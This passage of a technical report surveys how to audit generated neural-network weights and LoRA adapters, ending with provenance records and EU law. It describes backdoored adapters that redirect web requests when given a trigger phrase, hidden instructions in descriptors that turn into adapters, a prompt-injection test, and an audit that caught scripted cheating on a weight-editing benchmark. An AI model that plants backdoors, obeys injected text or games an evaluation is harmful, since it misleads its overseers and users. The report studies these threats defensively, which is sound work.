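Opus made a similar mistake about a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It described the network, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled the output for trees "frog". Opus reported reading the first and last layers closely but only sampling the middle. The results show that an accurate calculation can lead to a confident and completely wrong interpretation, but not how common such errors are, because Ahmed tested one model and ran most of the experiments once. An auditor can test for this kind of error by rearranging the outputs and asking the model again.

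### What a clean reading is worth

A reported fault is easy to check, because the auditor can run the network on inputs that match the description. Nusrat and Nusrat did this for all 49 faults that language models reported in their study. They confirmed 37, found 8 partly right and rejected 4. The auditor can add a confirmed fault to the specification and use a verifier to check for it in every other network from the same generator.

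A reading that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose 1% of networks have a backdoor, and a reader detects 94% of them and wrongly flags 20% of clean networks, as the oracle does at the setting described earlier. A network that passes then has about a 0.08% chance of having a backdoor. That is a useful reduction, but it applies only to the kind of backdoor used to measure those rates. Theory also shows that some planted behaviours escape every efficient test.

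Reading the weights can therefore expose a fault, but no study so far has used it to certify that a network is correct. A clean reading should not replace a proof or an error bound. The auditor should report it as a search that found no faults, and state who or what read the weights, with which tools and instructions.

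## Checking generated adapters for language models

Adapters for language models are the most mature use of weight generators. But nobody can write a complete specification for a language model, or prove that an adapter changes only what it should, so auditors have to rely on tests, comparisons with the unmodified model and the ability to undo the change.

### What people generate, and from what

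Doc-to-LoRA turns a document into an adapter. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train the hypernetwork to minimise the average of

KL(p(y | x, c) ‖ p_c(y | x)),

where c is the document, x a question and y an answer. The first distribution comes from the base model with the document in its prompt, and the second from the adapted model without it. KL measures how far apart they are. On SQuAD, a reading test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the base model's score with the passage in its prompt.

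Other generators start from "skills", which are written procedures for AI agents. *LatentSkill* (2026) and *Parametric Skills* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) convert each skill into an adapter so that the agent doesn't have to reread the text at every step.

Program-as-Weights generates an adapter from a task description. An off-the-shelf language model first rewrites the description more clearly and adds a few examples. A second model reads both versions and chooses how to mix 64 shared templates into each of the adapter's thin matrices. This takes 2.33 seconds and produces a 23-megabyte adapter. When the adapter runs, software also puts the rewritten description before every input, so an auditor who examines only the adapter misses the other part of the program.

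On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Python programs written by a language model scored 35.8%, about half the adapters' 73.8%. Code was the better choice for games with clear rules.

### Lost abilities and lost refusals

A generated adapter can make a model worse at things it could already do. Zhao and colleagues tested three language models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

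| Base model | No skill | Skill in the prompt | Adapter from SHINE | Adapter from Parametric Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 75.9 | 18.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.3 | 63.5 | 42.3 | 95.3 |

SHINE's hypernetwork had learned only from general text. That training probably caused the damage, because Parametric Skills uses the same design with further training on skills. LatentSkill also trained SHINE on agent tasks, and the resulting adapters raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 43.6% to 59.3% on the paper's version of the test. An auditor should therefore always include the unadapted model in the comparison, and should be wary of descriptors unlike those the generator learned from.

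The evidence on refusals of harmful requests comes from ordinary fine-tuning. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites studies showing that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety across different models, sizes and types of adapter, even when the training data are harmless. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) notes that developers could mix safety examples into the training data, but often lack good ones or can no longer use the original data.

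Generated adapters could have the same problem, since they change the same kinds of matrices. However, the main experiments on Program-as-Weights, LatentSkill and Parametric Skills measure task success, not refusals. One advantage of a hypernetwork is that adding refusal examples to its training once could improve every adapter it generates later.

*Compliance2LoRA* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to generate adapters that enforce chosen parts of a safety policy. Charakorn and colleagues suggest turning safety prompts into adapters. In such a system, removing or weakening the adapter would remove or weaken the safety rules.

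Overconfidence seems less of a concern. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) generated adapters for RoBERTa, an older language model. On a grammar task, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average, the same as with ordinary adapters.

Some side effects may be shared by every adapter a generator produces. For example, the hypernetwork in *Internalizer* (2026) builds part of each adapter without using the document. An auditor could test that part separately, and any fault in it would affect every user.

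### Conflicts with the model's knowledge and the prompt

An adapter may contain the right fact without changing the model's answer. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose 3,268 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly. For each question, they put one false answer in an adapter generated by SHINE and a different false answer in the prompt. The model gave the prompt's answer in 57.1% of cases, the adapter's in 27.2% and its original answer in 8.8%. The other answers matched none of these.

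When Zheng and colleagues swapped the two false answers, the overall shares hardly changed. The model's choice therefore depended more on a fact's source than on its content. The model was also more likely to keep its original answer when it had been very confident in it. They cite earlier work showing that a generated adapter can be too weak to replace a strongly held fact.

Suppose a company wants its assistant to give a refund deadline of 30 days instead of 14. If the software still inserts an old policy page into the prompt, the assistant may well continue to say 14. The tests should therefore use the prompts that the software will build from customers' questions.

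They should also check whether the assistant can apply the new fact. Zheng and colleagues found that the model often failed to combine facts from the adapter with facts from the prompt or its original knowledge. An assistant might correctly state the new deadline but still reject a return after 24 days.

### Controlling an adapter's strength

Software can make an adapter stronger or weaker by multiplying its change by a number α:

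W′ = W + (α/r)·BA,

where r is the adapter's rank. With α = 0 the model is the original one. The developers of LatentSkill tried nine values on ALFWorld tasks, in both familiar and new settings.

| Setting | No adapter (α = 0) | Best result | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 43.6% | 74.3% (α = 0.6) | 22.9% |
| New | 47.0% | 70.9% (α = 0.5) | 8.2% |

The best adapter strengths were close together, but a strength only about twice as high made the agent perform much worse than it did with no adapter. The best strength also differed between tasks, so an auditor should test the exact strength that the developer will use.

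A generator can limit the size of its changes by design. In *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026), the hypernetwork passes every number in A and B through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, so it lies between −r and r. The software then multiplies BA by 0.01α/r, with α = 8. Every weight therefore changes by at most

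(0.01 × 8/r) × r = 0.08,

whatever the document contains.

This proof covers the weights but shows little about behaviour. If a layer has 4,096 inputs of size 1, changing each weight by 0.08 could change an output by about 328. A tighter measure is the largest singular value of the weight change, which is the largest factor by which the change can multiply the length of an input. Software can compute this from A and B, but no published threshold separates safe adapters from unsafe ones.

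### Combining adapters

An agent may need several skills at once. Stacking the thin matrices of two adapters adds their changes exactly, giving B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Averaging the thin matrices instead gives

¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂),

which contains the products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. These belong to neither adapter, and nobody has tested them.

Exact addition can also cause problems. Suppose two adapters make the changes g + a and g + b, where g is a change both skills need. Their sum is 2g + a + b, so the shared part is twice as strong as intended. Generated adapters seem especially prone to this. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that adapters generated from different documents point in similar directions, while fine-tuned ones are nearly at right angles to each other. They got better results by merging the hypernetwork's internal values and then generating one adapter from the merged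 values.

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways to combine skills on agent tasks that need two or three of them. Joining the skills' texts and generating one adapter scored 50.9, compared with 47.0 for stacking separate adapters and 44.3 for averaging them. On the tasks with three skills, averaging scored 49.6, while the base model scored 53.5 with no skills.

LatentSkill's experiment ranked the methods differently. With one adapter for the relevant skill, the agent completed 21 of 31 tasks. It completed 20 with a second skill's adapter added, and 19 with the two texts joined. The best method, with 25 tasks completed, was to split the skills into parts, generate an adapter for each part and include shared parts only once. Such small differences could be due to chance, but neither experiment supports assuming that two good adapters will work well together.

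### Harmful text in the descriptor

Doc-to-LoRA trains its generator so that the adapted model behaves as if the document were in its prompt. If someone has hidden an instruction in the document, the generated adapter may therefore have the same effect as that instruction. The instruction would no longer appear in the prompt, where a filter or a person reading the logs might notice it. This risk follows from the training objective, but the experiments on these generators did not measure it.

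LatentSkill's security tests address a different threat, an attack added to the prompt that tries to take over the agent's instructions. The agent's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 52.9% to 8.6% when the skill was in the prompt, and from 74.3% to 38.6% when it was in an adapter. The adapter helped, but the attack still cut the success rate by almost half. These results do not show what happens when the skill text itself is malicious.

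The best defence is to read or filter the descriptor before generation. This is easier than auditing a fine-tuned adapter, whose training data may be missing or too long to read. The auditor can then regenerate the adapter from the approved text and confirm that it matches the delivered file. This check works only if the developer hasn't changed the adapter after generating it. Deng and colleagues, for example, refine their generated adapters with 100 steps of training, so an auditor would also need the training data and settings.

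The auditor can also question the adapted model. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) recovers a document's content this way, and rewording the questions rarely changed the content of the answers. Questioning could reveal unexpected material, but it probably wouldn't reveal behaviour that depends on a secret trigger.

### Reviewing a change against its brief

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, studied a task he calls update review. A team trusts a base model and receives a modified version from a supplier, with a brief describing what should have changed. A reviewer must decide whether the modified model does anything else that affects security.

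Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. Some versions had a backdoor that sent the requests to a different host when the prompt contained a secret phrase. He did not give the reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, the raw weights. A script first summarised the change on one page with two tables:

- **Main directions.** The script finds the main directions in which each layer's output has changed, and lists the words most closely aligned with them.
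- **Last layer.** For each of 115 tokens from ordinary sample answers, the script runs the last feed-forward block of both models on that token alone. It lists the tokens whose scores have risen most.

The script also compares these results with those from clean fine-tunes, so the reviewer can ignore normal changes. Astra read the page, the brief and six sample tasks, then estimated the probability that the model contained an unauthorised change. A probability above 50% counted as a flag.

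Bulut also tried comparing the models' outputs. The script ran both models on the six sample tasks with their correct answers and listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely under the modified model. This took only twelve forward passes and did not use the secret phrase.

| Models reviewed by Astra | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
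| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Comparing outputs worked because the backdoor slightly changed token probabilities even without its trigger. For example, a token's probability might rise from 0.0002 to 0.001. The model would still almost never write that token, so an ordinary test would miss the change. An attacker who knew about the method might be able to train the model to remove these small changes, but Bulut did not test such an attack.

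For full fine-tunes, the weight summary gave real evidence. Astra described the change correctly in all 40 cases it flagged. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, Astra flagged none of the 47, but when he removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. Astra also followed the brief, flagging only one of the 47 when the brief allowed the new host.

Astra did much worse on backdoors that the summary was not designed to show. It flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character in the host's name. Another language model proposed two more kinds of harmful change, and Astra flagged only 2 of the 16 models with those changes.

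Astra's performance may be due mostly to the summary. A simple script that read the same summary also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it raised 26 false alarms on the 320 clean ones. Averaged over all the main tests, balanced accuracy was 92.8% for Astra and 88.8% for the script, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The complete failure on adapters is partly due to Bulut's adapters changing only the attention matrices, which left the last feed-forward block unchanged and the second table empty. Doc-to-LoRA, LatentSkill and Program-as-Weights all change feed-forward matrices, so the second table might be more useful for their adapters. Nobody has tested this, because all the adapters in Bulut's study came from ordinary fine-tuning.

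Goworek and colleagues also had little success with adapters. They gave Astra the weights of pairs of adapters as plain text, as in their test on poisoned language models described earlier. In 23 of 32 runs, Astra identified the adapter that made a model lie or run scams, a result that guessing would match about 1% of the time. When one adapter had a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance, picking the right one in 13 of 32 runs, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning. It never identified the trigger or the planted behaviour.

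### Statistical detectors

Adapters can contain backdoors despite their small size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that an attacker can reliably plant them by corrupting the training data, and examines ways to detect them from both behaviour and weights.

Detectors that read weights often use an adapter's singular values, which are the sizes of the independent pieces of the change it makes to the model's weights. If the values are 10, 1 and 1, the first piece accounts for 98% of the sum of their squares, compared with a third if they are 4, 4 and 4. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that patterns in these values reveal what an adapter was trained for and predict whether the model will comply with harmful requests.

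Bulut describes one detector that uses twenty of these statistics from a single layer, and another, PEFTGuard, that uses changes to the attention matrices throughout the model. Both were trained on labelled collections of clean and backdoored adapters. A third method is designed to detect models whose refusals have been removed, but its weight signal responds to any low-rank change, so it would respond to every adapter.

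These detectors may not work on generated adapters. Yang and colleagues found that generated adapters concentrate much more of their change in a few directions than fine-tuned ones do. A detector that learned what is normal from fine-tuned adapters could flag every generated adapter, or miss the unusual ones among them.

The auditor should compare each adapter with reference adapters that the same generator made from harmless descriptions. Program-as-Weights takes 2.33 seconds to generate an adapter, so it could produce 100 reference adapters in about four minutes. The comparison would not reveal a fault in the generator itself, because the reference adapters would share it. To find that kind of fault, the auditor has to compare the adapted models with the base model.

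### A procedure for accepting an adapter

The following steps combine the methods above. No study has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Fix the base model.** The tests apply to one exact version, including its number format. Compressing Program-as-Weights' base model to 4 bits lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, so the effect on generated adapters can be small, but an average could hide larger changes on some tasks.

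2. **Write the brief and read the descriptor.** The brief can take the same form as the one for the refund deadline. Bulut's results show that a reviewer can use a brief effectively, though only for full fine-tunes of small models. Reading the descriptor is sensible, but no experiment has measured how many harmful adapters it prevents.

3. **Compare outputs with the base model.** Use ordinary tasks and look for changes in probabilities as well as in the final text. This has the best evidence of any step for detecting backdoors in adapters, but only for fine-tuned ones. It is also cheap enough to run on every adapter. For the generator that makes 17,280 adapters a day, six sample tasks would take 1.2 forward passes a second, since the base model's results can be reused. If Astra reviewed each result in 11.7 seconds, as it typically did with Bulut's pages, three reviews would have to run at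 once. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 48 would produce 360 false alarms a day, so the system would need an automatic response, such as rejecting the adapter.

4. **Test safety and abilities.** Give the adapted model requests that the base model refuses, tasks that it does well and questions that combine new facts with old ones. If the adapted model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen harmful requests, at most 1% of similar requests would get through, with 95% confidence. Running this test on every adapter would take over 5 million answers a day. It would be more practical to test 300 randomly chosen adapters thoroughly. If none fails, at most 1% of the generator's adapters would fail the same test, provided users keep requesting similar adapters. Lost abilities and conflicts between facts are measured problems of generated adapters, while the evidence on refusals comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

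5. **Limit the adapter's size and strength.** Software can enforce a limit on every adapter, and the LatentSkill results show that too much strength is harmful. No evidence shows that a small adapter is safe.

6. **Check combinations.** Test every set of adapters that the system can load together, at the strengths it will use. If there are too many sets, restrict which ones the system may load. With 20 adapters, there are already 190 pairs. Experiments on generated adapters support this step, but they measured success at tasks and not safety.

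7. **Keep a way to remove it.** Store the adapter separately and leave the base model's file unchanged. Unloading the adapter then restores the original model exactly, which needs no experiment to confirm. Adding the adapter to the base weights and subtracting it later may not. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1, and subtracting 0.003 then gives about 0.996. The developer should also have the agent start a new conversation after removal, since text that the adapted model wrote earlier could still influence the original one.

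## Keeping a record that others can check

Proofs, error bounds and test results are useful only if people can tell which file each one is about. The audit trail described in the opening section records this.

### What the record contains

A record identifies each file by its hash, a short number computed from the file's contents, such as the 256-bit output of the standard hash function SHA-256. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Reordering a network's hidden units also changes the hash, even though the network still computes the same function.

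For a generated network, the record needs:

- the hashes of the generator, the base model (if there is one), the descriptor and the output
- the random seed, the generator's settings, the software versions and the number format
- the specification, the verifier and its version, its verdict and its proof
- the tests and their results
- every later edit, with the hashes before and after
- the person or program that approved the release

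The developer also has to keep the files themselves, because nobody can recover a file from its hash.

Suppose a small generator made the running example to meet y ≤ 1.6, and the owner later tightened the limit to 0.9. The record might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```
ENTRY 1   generated, 1 Dec 2026
  generator      smallgen 1.3        5b1e
  base model     none
  descriptor     request.txt         a07c
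  seed           41
  software       runner 2.0, 32-bit floats, CPU
  output         demo-v1             e93d
  previous entry none

ENTRY 2   checked, 1 Dec 2026
  file           e93d
  specification  y <= 1.6 for x1, x2 in [0, 1]    c2f8
  verifier       checker 0.9         verdict: proved
  proof          3 inequalities      18ab
  previous entry 9d40

ENTRY 3   edited, 2 Dec 2026, by R. Mori
  reason         limit lowered to 0.9
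  change         both output weights from 1 to 0.9
  file           e93d -> 71c4 (demo-v2)
  previous entry 36e7

ENTRY 4   checked, 2 Dec 2026
  file           71c4
  specification  y <= 0.9 for x1, x2 in [0, 1]    d615
  verifier       checker 0.9         verdict: proved
  proof          tree with 3 leaves  f02c
  test           output at (0.5, 0): was 0.5, now 0.45
  previous entry b81a

ENTRY 5   released, 3 Dec 2026
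  file           71c4
  approved by    M. Sato             signature attached
  previous entry 04cd
```

If the network later outputs 1, an investigator starts by hashing the file that is running. If the hash is e93d, nobody replaced the old version, whose certificate covered only the limit of 1.6. If the hash is 71c4, the proof rules out any output above 0.9 for permitted inputs. In that case, either the input was out of range (x1 ≈ 1.06 and x2 = 0 would produce an output of 1), the software differs from the recorded version, or the verifier was wrong.

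The record has other uses. If a user complains that the output at (0.5, 0) has fallen, entry 4 shows that the developer knew this before release. If the generator turns out to be faulty, a search for 5b1e finds every other network that generator made. But the record cannot show whether 0.9 was the right limit.

### Hash chains

The "previous entry" lines form a hash chain. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link.

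In a toy version of a hash chain, each hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (new entry), starting from 0. The entries 12, 30 and 45 give hashes of 12, 14 and 43. If somebody changes the second entry to 31, the hashes become 12, 15 and 50, and anyone who noted the final 43 will see that something has changed. A forger could easily find other entries that give a final hash of 43, but with SHA-256 finding such a match is infeasible.

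The owner of the log can still rewrite the whole chain and recompute every hash. To prevent this, the owner should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party who records the date. The experiment log that Bhattacharjee and colleagues called "self-attested" lacked this step.

WeightBench, the benchmark for language models that edit weights, uses such a chain. Its software adds an entry whenever the language model runs a neural network, uses a permitted probe or triggers one of the software's guards. Marasini and colleagues compute the scores from these entries rather than from the language model's report, so the model gains nothing by understating how often it ran the network. An audit then compares the language model's transcript with traces from the guards and a log of network traffic. It checks for 28 kinds of problem, including missing or altered evidence, and any run with a problem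 scores zero until a person reviews it.

Marasini and colleagues tested the audit with 29 scripted cheats, such as hidden gradient descent, and ran each three times. The audit caught 28 of them every time. The remaining cheat should have triggered the missing-transcript flag but didn't, although the sandbox still blocked it. None of the 30 honest scripts caused a false alarm. This is good evidence about cheats that the designers thought of. In the real evaluation, the audit quarantined 39 of 312 runs. Nobody has reviewed them yet, so the number of genuine violations is unknown.

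A developer of a weight generator should copy this arrangement. Software that the generator cannot alter should write the record, and a gap in the record should count as a failed check.

### Signatures

A hash shows that two files are the same, but showing who approved them takes a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The program that loads the network can check the signature automatically and refuse any file without a valid one. A thief who obtains the private key can sign anything, so the developer also needs a way to cancel stolen keys.

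For an adapter, the signature should also cover the adapter's strength and the hash of the base model. Otherwise someone could load a properly signed adapter onto another model, or at twice the strength the auditor tested.

For a generator that makes 17,280 adapters a day, one signature can cover the whole day's output if software combines the adapters' hashes in a Merkle tree. The software hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. The signature goes on that final hash. To show that a given adapter belongs to the set, the developer supplies at most 15 other hashes, or 480 bytes. At this volume the signature means only that a program's checks passed, so the record should name that program as the approver.

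### Trusted hardware

A signature on a finished file does not show that the stated generator made it. Some processors can provide evidence of that through attestation:

1. The processor hashes a program and loads it into a protected area of memory.
2. The program hashes the generator and the descriptor, generates the network and hashes the result.
3. The processor signs a report containing all these hashes, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
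4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of a version whose code someone has reviewed.

Attestation avoids the heavy extra computation of a cryptographic proof because the processor runs the program normally. But the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken its protection. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) include attestation as an option in the system they describe in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. They argue that hardware alone cannot settle disputes over which data a developer used, so they combine it with cryptographic proofs.

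### Proving how a network was made

With a cryptographic proof, the checker doesn't need to trust the hardware. The prover first commits to a model by publishing a hash of its weights, then runs the model and proves that the output follows from those weights and the input. Checking the proof can take far less work than repeating the run, because a random check can test many calculations at once.

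The small adapter in the opening section had matrices B = (1, 2, 0) and A = (3, 0, −1), and the rows of their product were (3, 0, −1), (6, 0, −2) and (0, 0, 0). A checker can test a claimed product by picking random numbers, such as r = (1, 2, 5). Multiplying A by r gives −2, and multiplying B by −2 gives (−2, −4, 0). The claimed product times r should give the same three numbers, and it does. If the 6 had been a 7, the second number would have been −3 instead of −4. For large matrices, this check takes much less work than multiplying them again, and a prover who cannot predict r will almost certainly fail if any entry is wrong.

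Practical systems extend such checks to every operation in a network. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights. The largest recent system is FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents as a way to confirm that a response came from the model the provider claims to run. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a similar system for openly available models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a model's score on texts an auditor chooses. It also quotes figures for the resources needed by Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves ordinary training.

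| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a text | 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion active per token | 1,024-token texts at 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
| Sable | A whole reply | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 MiB |
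| Akgül and colleagues' system | LoRA fine-tuning | Not comparable | 16.8–31.2 seconds per training step | 4–6 MB for the whole run |
| Kaizen | Ordinary training | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per training step | 1.63 MB |

Proving still costs far more than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable's is 41 to 50 times, which comes to 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method and compares it with an older system, zkLLM, which takes 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In the faster method, the server commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those along a path through the network, so a single check can miss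 an error elsewhere.

These systems are more promising for weight generators than for trained networks, because a hypernetwork produces its weights in a single run, whereas proving that training produced certain weights means proving every step. None of these papers proves a hypernetwork's output, but SHINE, for example, mostly consists of running a language model over a passage once, which is the kind of computation Sable already handles. If each proof took the same resources as Sable's 4,096-token example, proving 17,280 adapters a day would require 19 GPUs, about $1,100 and 2.2 TiB of storage. Further training adds to the proving time. Deng and colleagues refine each adapter with 100 training steps, which would take 28 to 52 minutes to prove at Akgül and colleagues' speeds.

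If the auditor can have a copy of the generator, regenerating the network and comparing hashes takes much less computation than a proof. A proof is mainly useful when the generator is secret. Sable is unsuitable for that case because, by Solberg's estimate, its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, which this generator would reach on its second day. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights.

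Ordinary floating-point results change with the software and with the number of requests the server handles together, and one changed token can alter the rest of a reply. To get exact results, Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the integer version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof does not cover the original model, so the developer has to generate the network with the integer version and test the result.

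zkLLMPoT is useful for a different purpose. The supplier commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts. The texts are therefore fresh, as the error bounds in an earlier section require, although the auditor never sees the weights. Verification takes less than half a second. However, Liang and colleagues calculated the proving times by adding up separately measured operations on artificial data, and the times exclude the 138 to 206 seconds needed to commit to the weights.

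### Networks that nobody can generate again

When a language model in the cloud writes the weights, the developer usually has no copy of that model to hash and cannot repeat the result. Gross set the models to always choose the most likely token and recorded the seeds, but still ran each experiment three times because cloud services do not guarantee identical answers. The provider may also change the model without changing its name.

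Others can check a network written by a language model even if they can't hash the model, because the network's weights stay fixed. Gross gives the exact versions of Storm and the other software, so anyone with the weights and the environment's code can recompute the probability of success. In place of the model's hash, the record should contain the full prompt and reply, the model's name and the date. Others can then use the record to prove the network's properties, but not its origin.

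The logs Takehi and colleagues released are a good example of disclosure. According to Maier, they contain every prompt and reply in the reported experiments, all the code that GPT-6 Astra ran and the information it received, the networks, and the evaluation behind each number. An audit of all 1,125 model turns confirmed that Astra had used only the permitted tools. Takehi and colleagues also published the repaired Qwen model as an exact list of changes. An engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, rebuilt it from the logs and repeated the evaluation without having Astra repeat the repair.

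The logs include summaries of Astra's reasoning, which may leave out what led to an edit. They also cover only the reported experiments, so readers cannot tell whether there were other, unreported attempts. A hash chain with outside timestamps, started before the first attempt, would make such attempts harder to hide.

### Storing adapters as text

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *vSFT* that when an adapter is generated from text, people can store and edit it in ordinary language and create the weights only when they need them. At 23 megabytes each, the size of a Program-as-Weights adapter, 17,280 adapters a day would fill almost 400 gigabytes. If each text took 10 kilobytes, storing the texts instead would take less than 0.2 gigabytes a day.

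In vSFT, an agent attempts a task, and after each failure a supervising model writes advice. A hypernetwork h turns the instructions, examples and recent advice, together called c, into an adapter, and each new adapter replaces the last. The agent's weights at attempt t are

θₜ = θ ⊕ h(cₜ),

where θ is the unchanged base model and ⊕ means attaching the adapter. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised success on ALFWorld by 13.9% over putting the advice in the prompt.

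The record has to fix the base model, the hypernetwork, the adapter's strength, the software and the number format, because the text alone does not determine the adapter. An update to the hypernetwork changes every adapter in the archive, even though the texts stay the same. The record must also preserve the exact text used for each attempt, because vSFT keeps only the latest pieces of advice.

Even with all of this fixed, rounding differences between machines may produce a slightly different file, which the original's certificate would not automatically cover. The developer can use arithmetic that always gives identical results, rerun the checks on each regenerated adapter, or keep every adapter that has a certificate. Keeping the file is safest when an adapter might cause an accident.

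Wen and colleagues also merge adapters from separate tasks into one lasting adapter. The merged adapter cannot be regenerated from a single text, so the record would have to list every component adapter and the merging rule.

### Provenance is not safety

A complete and true record shows where a network's weights came from, but the network can still be dangerous. For example, a hypernetwork might turn a document with a hidden instruction into a harmful adapter. The hashes would still match, the signature would be valid, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the stated generator produced these exact weights from that exact document.

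Only the certificates and test results in the record are relevant to safety. Liang and colleagues warn that even their certificates, which concern a model's actual performance, do not guarantee its safety more broadly.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires records for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Under Article 12, these systems must log events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace risks and significant changes. Providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. This documentation must describe how they developed the system, including any pre-trained parts from other companies, and contain test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Most of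 the sample record above would belong in it. Article 12 does not prescribe a hash chain or any other specific method of making logs tamper-evident.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The date that applies to a given developer depends on the amended text.

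Someone who changes a general-purpose model may legally become its provider and take on duties such as documenting the change. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computation it took to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

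Generated adapters fall far below this limit. A generator with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to read a 1,000-token description, about two billion times less than the limit. Even if the generator's own training counted, training it on 6 billion tokens would take only about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. A test based on computing power therefore misses changes that need little computation but have large effects on behaviour.

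The rules for high-risk systems do not depend on computing power. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that turns a general assistant into a tool for screening job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the adapter took only a second to generate. The same applies to anyone who substantially modifies an existing high-risk system. The Act defines a substantial modification as one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A provider might be able to describe the generator and a certified weight region in the original assessment, so that new networks from that region count as planned changes. The record would then have to show that each delivered network lies inside the region.
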